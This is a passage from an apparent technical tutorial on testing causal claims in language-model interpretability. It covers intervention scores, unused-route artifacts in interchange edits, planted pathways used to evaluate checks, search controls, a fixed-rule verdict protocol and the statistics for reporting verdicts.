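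Here δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The factor in the second formula makes the lowest possible score 0. For an edit that sets the property, completeness is the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. If a researcher sets a pelm to long and the probe then assigns 50 per cent to flat and 50 per cent to long, completeness is 0.5.

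Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for some other property before the edit, *P*, and after it, $\hat{P}$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}, P)}{m} \qquad\qquad m = \max(1 - \min P,\; \max P)$$

The divisor *m* is the largest possible change. Suppose a colour probe gives the pelm 90 per cent red and 10 per cent blue before the edit, and 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue afterwards. The distance is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.67.

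Canby and colleagues combine average completeness, *C*, and average selectivity, *S*, into a *reliability* score, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either average is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is 0 if its completeness is 0.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences like *the girl with the keys ___ the door*. The target property was the number of the subject, *girl*, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap, *keys*. Here are the scores at each method's most reliable setting:

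| Kind of edit | Methods | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sets the value, linear | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| sets the value, nonlinear | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| erases the value, linear | INLP, RLACE | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

AlterRep moves the hidden state across the boundaries of several linear classifiers. The nonlinear methods adjust the state until a small neural network classifies it as having the new value, and INLP and RLACE remove the directions that a linear classifier could use. For every method, raising the strength setting far enough made the edits less selective. AlterRep best balanced making the intended change with leaving other properties alone. At most strength settings, it also reduced BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb from 98.6 per cent to nearly zero, as expected if BERT chooses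 the verb by the subject's number.

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, so the large gap in completeness comes from erasing the value instead of setting it. Canby and colleagues point out that replacing *girl* with *girls* gives a sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The probe's training data therefore contained nothing like an erased state. The low score may come partly from how the probe classifies unfamiliar states and partly from information that the edit left behind. In the earlier example with vowels and consonants, erasing the component left a word that looked like an extreme consonant. If a probe gave "consonant" a probability of 1 for that word, the edit's completeness would be 0.

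These results cover one small model, its last layer and one other property. Selectivity measures only the effect on properties that have been probed, so a score of 0.95 for colour doesn't show whether the edit also changed the noun's memorised ending. A probe trained on known nouns may also misclassify new ones, so the researcher should first check that it correctly identifies the shape of unedited new nouns in sentences that make the shape clear.

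### Damage and random controls

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give incorrect answers about whether factual statements were true or false. They then removed parts of its hidden state and counted how often the answer switched. To guard against damage from the removal, they used a coherence check, which measures how many outputs are still possible answers to the question.

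To choose the parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They compared three sets of 16 features. The first set contained *shared* features, which ranked highly both in the weights of a truth probe and in their estimated effect on the answer. The second contained the features most closely aligned with the probe, regardless of their effect on the answer, and the third contained random features.

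| Features removed | Answers switched | Share of the hidden state's length removed |
|---|---|---|
| shared | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| closest to the probe | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| random | 0.8% | not reported |

Every output was still *True* or *False*, so the switches didn't come from garbled text. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either, because removing the features closest to the probe changed the state more but the answer less. That comparison is a better control than removing 16 random features, which probably changes the state very little because a hidden state uses only a few of the 16,384 features at once. A random control should match the real edit in how far it moves the state, as well as in the number of features or directions.

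A model that always answered *False* would pass the coherence check. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features switched 86 answers from *True* to *False* and 4 from *False* to *True*. Most answers were *True* to begin with, but the rates still differ, with 12 per cent of the *True* answers switching and 4 per cent of the *False* ones. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features have a real causal role, since they carry evidence for *True*. It also means the edit moved answers towards *False* and didn't make them more accurate.

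In the test with four endings, an edit that produces only *-ka* might likewise be restoring the default. The table of swaps between all the shapes would show this, and the researcher should also report how often the output is one of the four endings.

### Routes that the model does not normally use

An edit can leave the output perfectly coherent and still work in the wrong way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, and then computes an output *o*:

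$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad\qquad o = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

$h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. $h_2$ would affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Only $h_3$ passes the input on to the output.

Now suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5). They differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the swap adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

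The swap produced exactly the source's answer without changing $h_3$, the only value the network uses. The difference between the inputs came from $h_1$, and the edit passed it to $h_2$. No input could produce the state (3, 2, 1), because $h_2$ is always 0 in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like *Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to*. The model should continue with *Mary*, and it uses the order of the names to do so. The researchers used DAS to learn a direction for this order, then swapped the activations' components along that direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If the swap succeeds, the model writes *John* instead.

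They tried this in two places. One was inside the MLP of the ninth layer, a part of the layer that expands the state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded state can't affect anything afterwards, so there is a lot of room for disconnected directions. The other place was the hidden state at the end of the same layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 100 per cent means that no preference was left on average:

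| Place | What they swapped | Preference lost | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP | the learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| hidden state | everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| hidden state | the learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| hidden state | the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

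In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping the entire activation slightly strengthened the original answer. This contrast is the clearest symptom of an unused route, and finding it takes only one extra experiment. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also removed most of its effect. Neither symptom appeared in the hidden state. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so for the removal test there, the researchers removed the part that can't reach the three components known to pick out the name.

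### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that changing 4.2 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing. They add that a loss of preference can be misleading, because lowering a probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent halves the preference but changes nothing that matters. This is true in general, but GPT-2 typically gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Losing 46.7 per cent of that preference (on the log scale) leaves the right name about 6 times as probable. The direction clearly affects the model, though usually not enough to change the answer.

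Wu and colleagues' technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The obviously correct edit is to swap $h_3$, along (0, 0, 1). The part of this that lies along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along this vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct edit fails the check.

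However, the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, and the swap formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the vector, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss completely. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because removing the disconnected part leaves only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones in a real MLP, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

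Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions facts about how a network represents things. Makelov and colleagues partly agree about the toy network, where rotating the hidden values would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real model is different because the rotation would have to mix values from separate components.

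The two papers disagree less about the results. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, with the intervention changing 70 per cent of answers when applied to the hidden state and 4 per cent when applied to the MLP. Whether a working direction in the MLP is misleading depends on what the researcher claims about it. It gives the researcher some control over the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-2 normally stores the order of the names there.

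### Planting routes to see which checks find them

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong route, so it is hard to tell whether a check works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to two with about 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose between *is* and *are*, and the other between *he* and *she* after phrases like *the king from Paris said that*.

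Each pathway consists of 24 units that respond to a direction *u* in the input *x* of a later layer:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

The threshold *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of *u* · *x* on any test prompt. The units therefore stay at zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. The units become active only if an edit pushes the state past the threshold. Liu and Chen can then switch the pathways off and repeat the edit. If the edit no longer produces the right answer, its success depended on a planted pathway.

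Some pathways affected the answer directly, and others pushed either one or 64 existing neurons outside their normal range. The hardest kind to detect spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

The checks had to pick out the wrong-route successes among all successful edits. Liu and Chen score each check by the probability that it gives a random wrong-route success a higher value than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the ranges over the four models on the *he* or *she* task:

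| What the check measures | Neurons outside their range, or new units | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the edited state | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 |
| unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.90 | 0.35–0.48 |
| loss of preference when later neurons are held in range | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
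| the same, after moving later activity towards similar natural runs | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |

On this task, an edited state's distance to the nearest natural state did worse than guessing at identifying bad edits in every model, as did a related measure based on the local shape of the natural states. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which natural states rarely vary, was inconsistent. Wrong-route successes were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was enough to trigger another pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger push.

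This explanation depends partly on how the pathways were built. Their thresholds were just outside the natural range, and going past one by a single standard deviation changed the log-odds of the answer by about 3. A naturally occurring pathway might need a much bigger push, in which case distance could work better. A more basic weakness is that distance rises even for harmless edits that move the state in a direction later layers ignore.

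Their own check looks at what happens after the edit. It records the normal range of each later neuron in natural runs that gave the same answer, then repeats the edited run with every neuron held within its range. Let *D* be the log-odds in favour of the answer that the edit produced, $D_{\text{held}}$ the same figure with the neurons held in range, and $D_{\text{typical}}$ the median strength of the model's preference on natural prompts. The score is

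$$\frac{\max(0,\; D - D_{\text{held}})}{D_{\text{typical}}}$$

If an edit gives *she* log-odds of 4, holding the neurons in range reduces this to 1, and 3 is typical, then the score is 1. Unusual activity raises the score only if the answer depends on it. This is why the check did better than measuring unusual activity in later layers.

The high scores are partly a result of the test's setup, since holding a planted unit at its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching it off. The check was unreliable on the pathways that stayed within normal ranges, which are a fairer test. First moving the later activity towards that of similar natural runs helped in some models, but on the *he* or *she* task the check still did no better than guessing in Qwen2.5-7B.

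### Searches and large doses find these routes

DAS can select any direction that changes the answer, including one that works through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained the more visible kinds of hidden pathway. On the *he* or *she* task, hidden pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81 to 100 per cent of the cases where DAS succeeded. On the *is* or *are* task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, this happened in at most 7 per cent of successful cases.

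Learning the direction before adding the pathways reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When such directions were applied at up to four times the normal dose, 31 to 77 per cent of their successes on the *he* or *she* task still depended mainly on the pathways. This is another reason to report the smallest dose that works.

Liu and Chen tried penalising unusual activity in later layers, but only in GPT-2. This cut the pathways' share of successes from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. But the penalty did not solve the problem when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and nearly all of its remaining successes still came from the pathways.

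They also ran their check on the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of successes with ordinary methods depended on neurons outside their normal range, with one exception. About 30 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's successes on the *is* or *are* task (49 of 154 in one version) seemed to depend on such neurons when DAS could not use the most obvious directions.

These low rates are reassuring only for routes that the check can detect. In tests with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of successes that used a detectable kind of wrong route, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept every neuron in range. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and later layers may compensate when those neurons are restricted. Because the pathways were planted, we can't use the experiment to estimate how common such pathways are in ordinary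 models.

### Searches that can fit anything

A search can also succeed because it is flexible enough to match any rule. Liu and Chen cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a sufficiently expressive alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. DAS can only rotate the hidden state, which limits what it can fit. A map without such limits could work like a lookup table that returns, for each noun, a state that leads to the required ending. The match would then come from the map and reveal almost nothing about the model.

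Even a single direction can be too flexible if the task is too small. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that each changed one fact in GPT-2 XL, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It could therefore match a trivial rule that always returns the source's answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. In the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original direction.

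A control with random labels can expose some of these problems, but the term covers two different experiments. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, use one of them to test whether an edit is specific. They trained DAS on a grammatical choice in one language, such as *is* or *are* after *the man near the cabinet*, and then tested the learned direction in other languages. As a control, they measured whether the direction also changed the relative probability of two unrelated words, such as *dog* and *run*. It should not, because neither word depends on the subject's number.

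Across fifteen languages, four models and three grammatical constructions, directions carried over to other languages significantly better than to the unrelated words. They also did better than directions applied to a different construction. Boguraev and colleagues then kept the same sentences but measured the effect on *has* and *have* instead of *is* and *are*. The directions for number still worked, so it is unlikely that they only encoded "write *is*". In a construction based on sentences like *I know what she saw*, the effect on new words was usually not significantly larger than the effect on unrelated words.

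To test how flexible the search is, the researcher has to train it again on wrong answers, because the checks above change the words but keep the direction the same. In the invented language, this means giving each noun a random shape and training DAS to produce the endings that follow from it. If DAS does nearly as well on its training nouns as it did with the real shapes, its earlier success on those nouns is weak evidence about shape. Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes work the same way.

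### What new items can settle

The best check for memorisation is to test on nouns that were not used in the search. A lookup table has no entry for a new noun, and random shapes contain no pattern that would carry over to one. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfit when they trained it on only a few names, and a test with other names can detect this.

A flexible map could still pass a test on held-out nouns by computing the shape itself. Suppose the hidden state of a new noun contains the verb *roll*, and the map learns to turn *roll* into "round" and "round" into *-to*. It would give the right ending for any noun whose hidden state contains *roll*, even if the model never makes this connection. A test on held-out nouns therefore also needs to limit the search, for example to one direction or a small subspace.

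Testing on new items does little to reveal whether an intervention works through an unused route. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 was tested only on names, objects, places and sentence patterns that were absent from the direction's training data, and Liu and Chen also evaluated their edits on held-out pairs. An unused route responds to a direction in the state, and new items vary along that direction just as the old ones do.

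Well-chosen new items help show whether an edit changed only the intended property. If every known round noun ends in a vowel, an edit meant to change the model's representation of shape may also change its representation of spelling. Testing more round nouns that end in a vowel will not reveal this, but testing some that end in a consonant might.

New items can make the problem of off-range states worse, because they may be unusual before anyone edits them. Kim and Lee's invented tokens were further from their nearest neighbours than real words are, and Cacioli's new nouns had almost identical hidden states. The normal ranges from known nouns may not fit such items, so the researcher should measure how far the new items fall outside those ranges before and after editing, and compare the two.

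### Minimum controls

An experiment that claims to change a property inside a new item should include at least these controls:

- Use a separately trained probe to measure how far the property changed and how far at least one likely rival cue changed, on the new items themselves.
- Insert the value that the item already has, which should leave the answer alone, and then insert every other value.
- Report how many outputs are still possible answers.
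- Repeat the edit along random directions, moving the state equally far.
- Swap the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction works, suspect an unused route and hold the later neurons within their normal ranges.
- Retrain the search with shuffled values of the property, and compare both versions on held-out items.
- Apply the finished edit to unrelated words, where it should do nothing, and to a different behaviour that depends on the same property, where it should work.

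## Reaching and reporting a verdict

A researcher has to combine the results of these controls with the scores and the input swaps, and they don't always agree. The table below gives the conclusion that each pattern of results allows in the test with four endings, assuming that people who know the rule can answer the items.

| Coarsened score | Within-group score | Input swap | Internal edit | Controls | Conclusion allowed | Next test |
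|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | right ending | right ending | pass | Shape decides the ending for nouns like these | Other kinds of noun and sentence |
| high | chance | right group | right group | pass | The model uses the two groups | More nouns, to look for a weak finer distinction |
| high | high | old ending stays | not tried | – | A rival cue produces the answers | Change the rival cues one at a time |
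| high | high | right ending | no effect | pass | Answers follow shape, by an unknown mechanism | Edit a larger part of the state, or several places together |
| high | high | right ending | right ending | fail | Answers follow shape, but the edit adds no evidence | A smaller dose or another layer |
| high | near zero | wrong ending, right group | wrong ending, right group | pass | The model tells the shapes apart but swaps their endings | Check the endings it learned for known nouns |
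| chance | chance | no consistent change | right ending | pass | Shape can decide the ending, but the model doesn't infer it from these sentences | Clearer sentences |
| high for one kind of noun | high for that kind | right ending for that kind | right ending for that kind | pass | Shape decides the ending for that kind of noun | Find out what differs about the other kind |
| chance | chance | no change | no effect | pass | No evidence that the model uses shape | The same tests on known nouns |

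A successful input swap still counts even if editing the model's internals has no effect on its behaviour, because property-sensitive generalisation is a claim about behaviour, and a clean swap tests it directly. The researcher may have edited the wrong place, or the model may have more than one way to reach the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the second case *overdetermination*, and cites work in which removing a component left behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensated. If two pathways both carry the shape of a pelm, the model may still produce *-ka* when the researcher changes the shape in only one of them. Changing it in both at once would test this.

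In the reverse pattern, an internal edit has an effect but the model behaves poorly. This usually means that the edit supplied something the model couldn't infer, such as the shape implied by a sentence about rolling. Before accepting this explanation, the researcher should rule out that the edit worked through a route the model doesn't otherwise use, because poor behaviour provides no independent evidence that the model uses that route.

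A model may succeed on only one kind of novel item for different reasons. If it succeeds on invented strings but fails on newly added tokens, the new embeddings may be too alike for it to tell them apart, as they were in Cacioli's models. If it succeeds on new tokens but fails on invented strings, the familiar pieces of the strings may bias it towards known words. In both cases the model may have the rule but be unable to apply it to one kind of item, so the verdict should cover only the kind on which the model succeeded.

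### A protocol with fixed rules

Researchers who choose how to combine the evidence after they see it can usually find a favourable reading. Cao and Wang (2026) fixed the rules for combining it beforehand in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*. They studied small T5 models that translate sentences into logical forms, such as help(agent=freya, theme=kira) for a sentence in which Freya helps Kira. A model that can do this for new combinations of familiar words may be tracking who does what to whom, or it may be using a shortcut.

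Their data consist of 96 sets of seven sentences. Each set has an easy sentence, a target sentence with the same meaning (usually in a harder construction), and five variants that each change one thing, for example by exchanging the two people. The protocol collects evidence in seven blocks:

| Block | What it tests | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | whether the output is correct on new combinations | at most 4% of the weight |
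| presence | whether a simple classifier can read the roles from the hidden states, beyond surface cues | evidence that the signal is readable |
| interchange | whether moving the signal between matched sentences changes the output as predicted | evidence of use |
| necessity | whether weakening the signal damages the relevant part of the output | evidence of use |
| repair | whether the signal from the easy sentence improves the output for the hard one | evidence of use |
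| item linkage | whether the effects occur on the items that the explanation predicts | gate, above 50% |
| realism | whether the edited states resemble natural ones | gate, above 60% |

A gate is a condition that strong results elsewhere can't outweigh. The other blocks contribute scores, which Cao and Wang put on a common scale. If *x* is a measurement for which higher values count in favour, τ its threshold and *s* a scale, the score is

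$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - \tau)/s}}$$

In one set, interchange had an effect of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control. The difference is 0.331, the threshold is 0.245 and the scale is 0.05, so the score is about 0.85. A measurement exactly at its threshold scores 0.5.

The outcome is one of four states. *Unsupported* means the tests found no adequate evidence for the signal or its use. *Present-only* means the signal is readable, but there is not enough evidence that it is used. *Causal-use* requires evidence that the signal is present and used, and a pass at both gates. The outcome is *Undetermined* if 20 per cent or more of the required evidence is missing, if the best state leads the next by 0.10 or less, or if the gates fail or conflict.

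No single block can establish *Causal-use*, because a positive result in any block could have another explanation that only a different block can rule out. The model may produce correct outputs by using a shortcut, and a readable signal may have no effect on the answer. A successful interchange shows an effect, but the edit may have worked by putting the model in an unusual state, or it may have improved the average without affecting the items it should have affected.

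To set the thresholds, Cao and Wang built models whose status they knew. For *Present-only*, they took a well-trained model, in which one part reads the sentence and another writes the output, and cut the connection between the two parts to a quarter of its strength. The roles remained readable, but the model could make little use of them. They used such models to fix the rules before interpreting any result for the models they wanted to judge.

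Cao and Wang then judged two explanations. The first, that the models keep track of which person fills which role, received the verdict *Causal-use* in all five training runs. The second, that the behaviour comes from more distributed patterns, received *Unsupported*. To test the second, they listed 36 candidate patterns in three classes in advance. Only one class had enough promising candidates to continue, and all 12 of its members failed. When they planted a pattern in that class, the search found it in each of three runs, so the search could have succeeded there. They had no such check for the other two classes, and the *Unsupported* verdict doesn't extend to patterns outside the list.

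Of 41 cases with known status, 7 were causal and 34 were noncausal. Treating every readable signal as used produced 13 false claims of causal use, accepting interventions without the gates produced 7, and the full protocol produced 1. The full protocol recognised all 7 causal cases, so the 6 cases on which it abstained must have been noncausal. Those abstentions may account for the entire fall from 7 false claims to 1. Abstaining is better than making a false claim, but it doesn't mean that the protocol classified those cases correctly.

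It is weakest at distinguishing information that is merely readable from information the model uses, which is the distinction that matters most here. In separate tests on held-out models, it recognised only one of two *Present-only* models for the first explanation and one of three for the second. The realism gate is also fairly lenient, since it allows 40 per cent of edited states to fail. A gate of this kind would miss many wrong routes if it relied on distance from natural states, a measure that did worse than guessing in most of Liu and Chen's tests. Cao and Wang tested only T5 models, on artificial sentences, so their thresholds need recalibrating before they are used on other models.

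### Items and training runs

Suppose a researcher trains a model five times from different random starting points, called seeds, and tests each version on the same nouns. Each version puts 190 nouns in the right group, and the within-group accuracies are 95, 91, 88, 80 and 71 per cent, an average of 85 per cent. Treating the 950 answers as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 83 to 87 per cent.

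That interval is far too narrow for a claim about what this kind of training produces, because the versions differ much more than sampling of nouns would explain. Their standard deviation is 9.6 points. With only five runs, the interval for the average is

$$85 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{9.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 97$$

where 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five values give a poor estimate of the spread. Testing another thousand nouns would barely narrow this interval, whereas training more versions would. If the claim concerns one released model, variation between training runs doesn't matter, but the random starting points of a search such as DAS still do.

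Items that share a sentence frame or a design aren't independent either. Cao and Wang handle this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result. They draw whole sets of seven sentences, so that related sentences stay together. Over 1,000 samples from one training run, the advantage of interchange over its strongest control was 0.337, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.301 to 0.371. They report the five training runs separately, because resampling sentences doesn't show how another run would turn out.

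For within-group accuracy in a single run, the *Wilson interval* works better than adding and subtracting standard errors when the score is extreme. With a proportion *p* of *n* answers correct and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If all 20 hollow nouns in the right group have the right ending, the interval for the true rate is 84 to 100 per cent. The protocol made one false claim in 34 noncausal cases, which gives an interval of about 0.5 to 15 per cent for its rate of false claims.

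### Searching many places

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of places examined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction still correlated with whether a film review was positive.

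Searching for shape across 24 layers and 4 positions takes 96 tests. If shape has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold is $1 - 0.95^{96}$, or over 99 per cent. Dividing the threshold by 96 keeps this chance below 5 per cent, but is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results.

A better correction repeats the entire search with shuffled shapes and records the largest effect each time. If *B* shuffled searches produce *m* effects at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is (*m* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Twenty shuffled searches are enough to get below 5 per cent if none produces an effect that large, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Shuffling tests whether the search found a real relation to shape. It is worth separately repeating the search on a network with random weights to test whether the relation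 depends on what the model learned.

Picking the place with the largest effect exaggerates the size of that effect, even if the *p*-value is corrected. Suppose that a swap succeeds 50 per cent of the time at all 96 places, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 96 measurements will be about 62 per cent on average. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the place using some nouns and measure the effect on others. The same applies to the dose, the number of directions and anything else the researcher adjusts.

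### Claiming that something has no effect

To rule out spelling as a rival cue, a researcher needs an equivalence test, for which they choose a range of negligible differences beforehand. They can claim equivalence at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that range.

Cao and Wang planted signals of both kinds in their models and found an advantage over controls of 0.335 for one kind and 0.309 for the other. The difference, 0.026, was within the ±0.060 range they had set in advance. But they didn't calculate an interval for the difference, and they rightly say that the comparison doesn't establish equal sensitivity.

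We can get a rough idea of what an interval might look like by borrowing the uncertainty from their main experiment, where the interval from 0.301 to 0.371 implies a standard error of about 0.018. If both advantages had that standard error and were independent, the 90 per cent interval for their difference would be

$$0.026 \pm 1.645 \times \sqrt{0.018^2 + 0.018^2} \approx -0.016 \text{ to } 0.068$$

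This extends past 0.060, so the test would not establish equivalence, even though the difference itself is well inside the range. It would not establish a difference either.

### A hypothetical verdict from start to finish

This example is invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model with 3 billion parameters uses shape to choose among the four endings. She trains five copies, each with a different seed, on 400 nouns, 100 of each shape. Before testing, she writes down the rule, the rival cues and the analysis, and decides to ignore any rival cue whose effect is smaller than 5 percentage points.

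She then invents 200 nouns, 50 of each shape, and checks that neither the nouns nor their forms with endings occur in the training data. Each has its own one-sentence description. People who have learned the four endings get 97 per cent of the items right, so the sentences contain enough information. The models' results are:

| Run | In the right group | Exactly right | Within-group accuracy | 95% interval |
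|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 181 | 93% | 89–96% |
| 2 | 192 | 175 | 91% | 86–94% |
| 3 | 195 | 184 | 94% | 90–97% |
| 4 | 190 | 169 | 89% | 84–93% |
| 5 | 193 | 98 | 51% | 44–58% |

The coarsened scores are all between 95 and 98 per cent, so they don't show that run 5 is different. Averaging run 5 with the other runs would give 84 per cent, which doesn't describe any of the five models. She therefore reports run 5 separately.

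Next she swaps the shapes of two nouns in the same sentence, turning *the pelm is flat and the dorv is long* into *the pelm is long and the dorv is flat*. The ending changes as predicted for 86 to 92 per cent of nouns in runs 1 to 4, but for 3 per cent in run 5. Swapping flat with round in run 5 still moves almost every noun to the other group.

She also changes each noun's spelling, the verb in its sentence and the ending on another noun in the prompt, one at a time. In run 1, changing the spelling turns 4 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1, which is within her limit. The effects of changing the verb and the other noun's ending are also within the limit in runs 1 to 4.

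For the internal test, she estimates a three-dimensional shape subspace from ordinary English nouns such as *ball* and *plate*. She tries 48 combinations of layer and position on the known nouns and picks the best for each run. In runs 1 to 4, that combination beats the best result from each of the 99 searches with shuffled shapes, so the *p*-value is 0.01 for each run.

She then tests the chosen places on the 200 new nouns, replacing each noun's shape with the other shape in its group. In run 1, 168 nouns (84 per cent, interval 78 to 88) take the predicted ending. Inserting the shape a noun already has changes 2 per cent of endings, and random edits of the same size change 3 per cent. Nearly all outputs are still one of the four endings, and swapping the whole state at that place works about as well as swapping the subspace. Runs 2 to 4 give similar results. In run 5, the edit moves nouns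 between groups but not within them.

Finally, she adds 40 new tokens to the model from run 1 and trains their embeddings on a few sentences each. It puts 38 in the right group and gets 22 of those exactly right, a within-group accuracy of 58 per cent with an interval from 42 to 72. This is compatible with guessing and with a substantial ability to tell the shapes apart, so she reaches no conclusion about new tokens. Her verdict is:

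> In four of five training runs of this 3-billion-parameter model, the shape described in a single sentence determined which of four endings the model gave an invented noun. This result is not due to a default answer, the noun's spelling, the verb or copying from the prompt. In the fifth run, the model distinguished only flat or long things from round or hollow ones. The tests on newly added tokens were inconclusive.

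### How far the verdict extends

A model that passes this test may not do well on longer descriptions or rarer constructions. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) examined a related question in three families of language models, OLMo, OPT and SmolLM. It measured the models' performance repeatedly during training on a task, using several test sets that each differed from the training data.

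Scores on two such test sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this common cause, Boglioni and colleagues calculate a *partial correlation*. If *A* and *B* are the scores on two unfamiliar test sets and *D* is the score on familiar data, it is

$$r_{AB \cdot D} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AD}\,r_{BD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AD}^2)(1 - r_{BD}^2)}}$$

For example, suppose *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with *D*. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so almost no linear relation between the two test sets remains after controlling for *D*.

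Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in these partial correlations. Whether the correlation between two test sets was positive or negative depended strongly on the model. Success on one kind of unfamiliar item therefore does little to predict success on another once ordinary performance is taken into account. The result concerns only scores, so it doesn't show whether knowing how a model chooses its answers would allow better predictions.

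*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to set out what different kinds of evidence about mechanisms support. The ladder separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. A probe that reads shape from a hidden state supports the claim that shape is decodable there. An interchange supports the claim that the edit changes the ending, on average, for the nouns tested. It doesn't show that the edited part is the only mechanism, or that the model couldn't choose an ending without it.

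The counterfactual claim is that this pelm would have taken *-to* if it had been round. Such claims are easier to test in language models than in most systems, because a researcher can run the same model again with only the shape changed. But the researcher can't run every noun, so a verdict about new nouns in general is a prediction about unseen examples. The conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls such predictions "often unverifiable in current studies".

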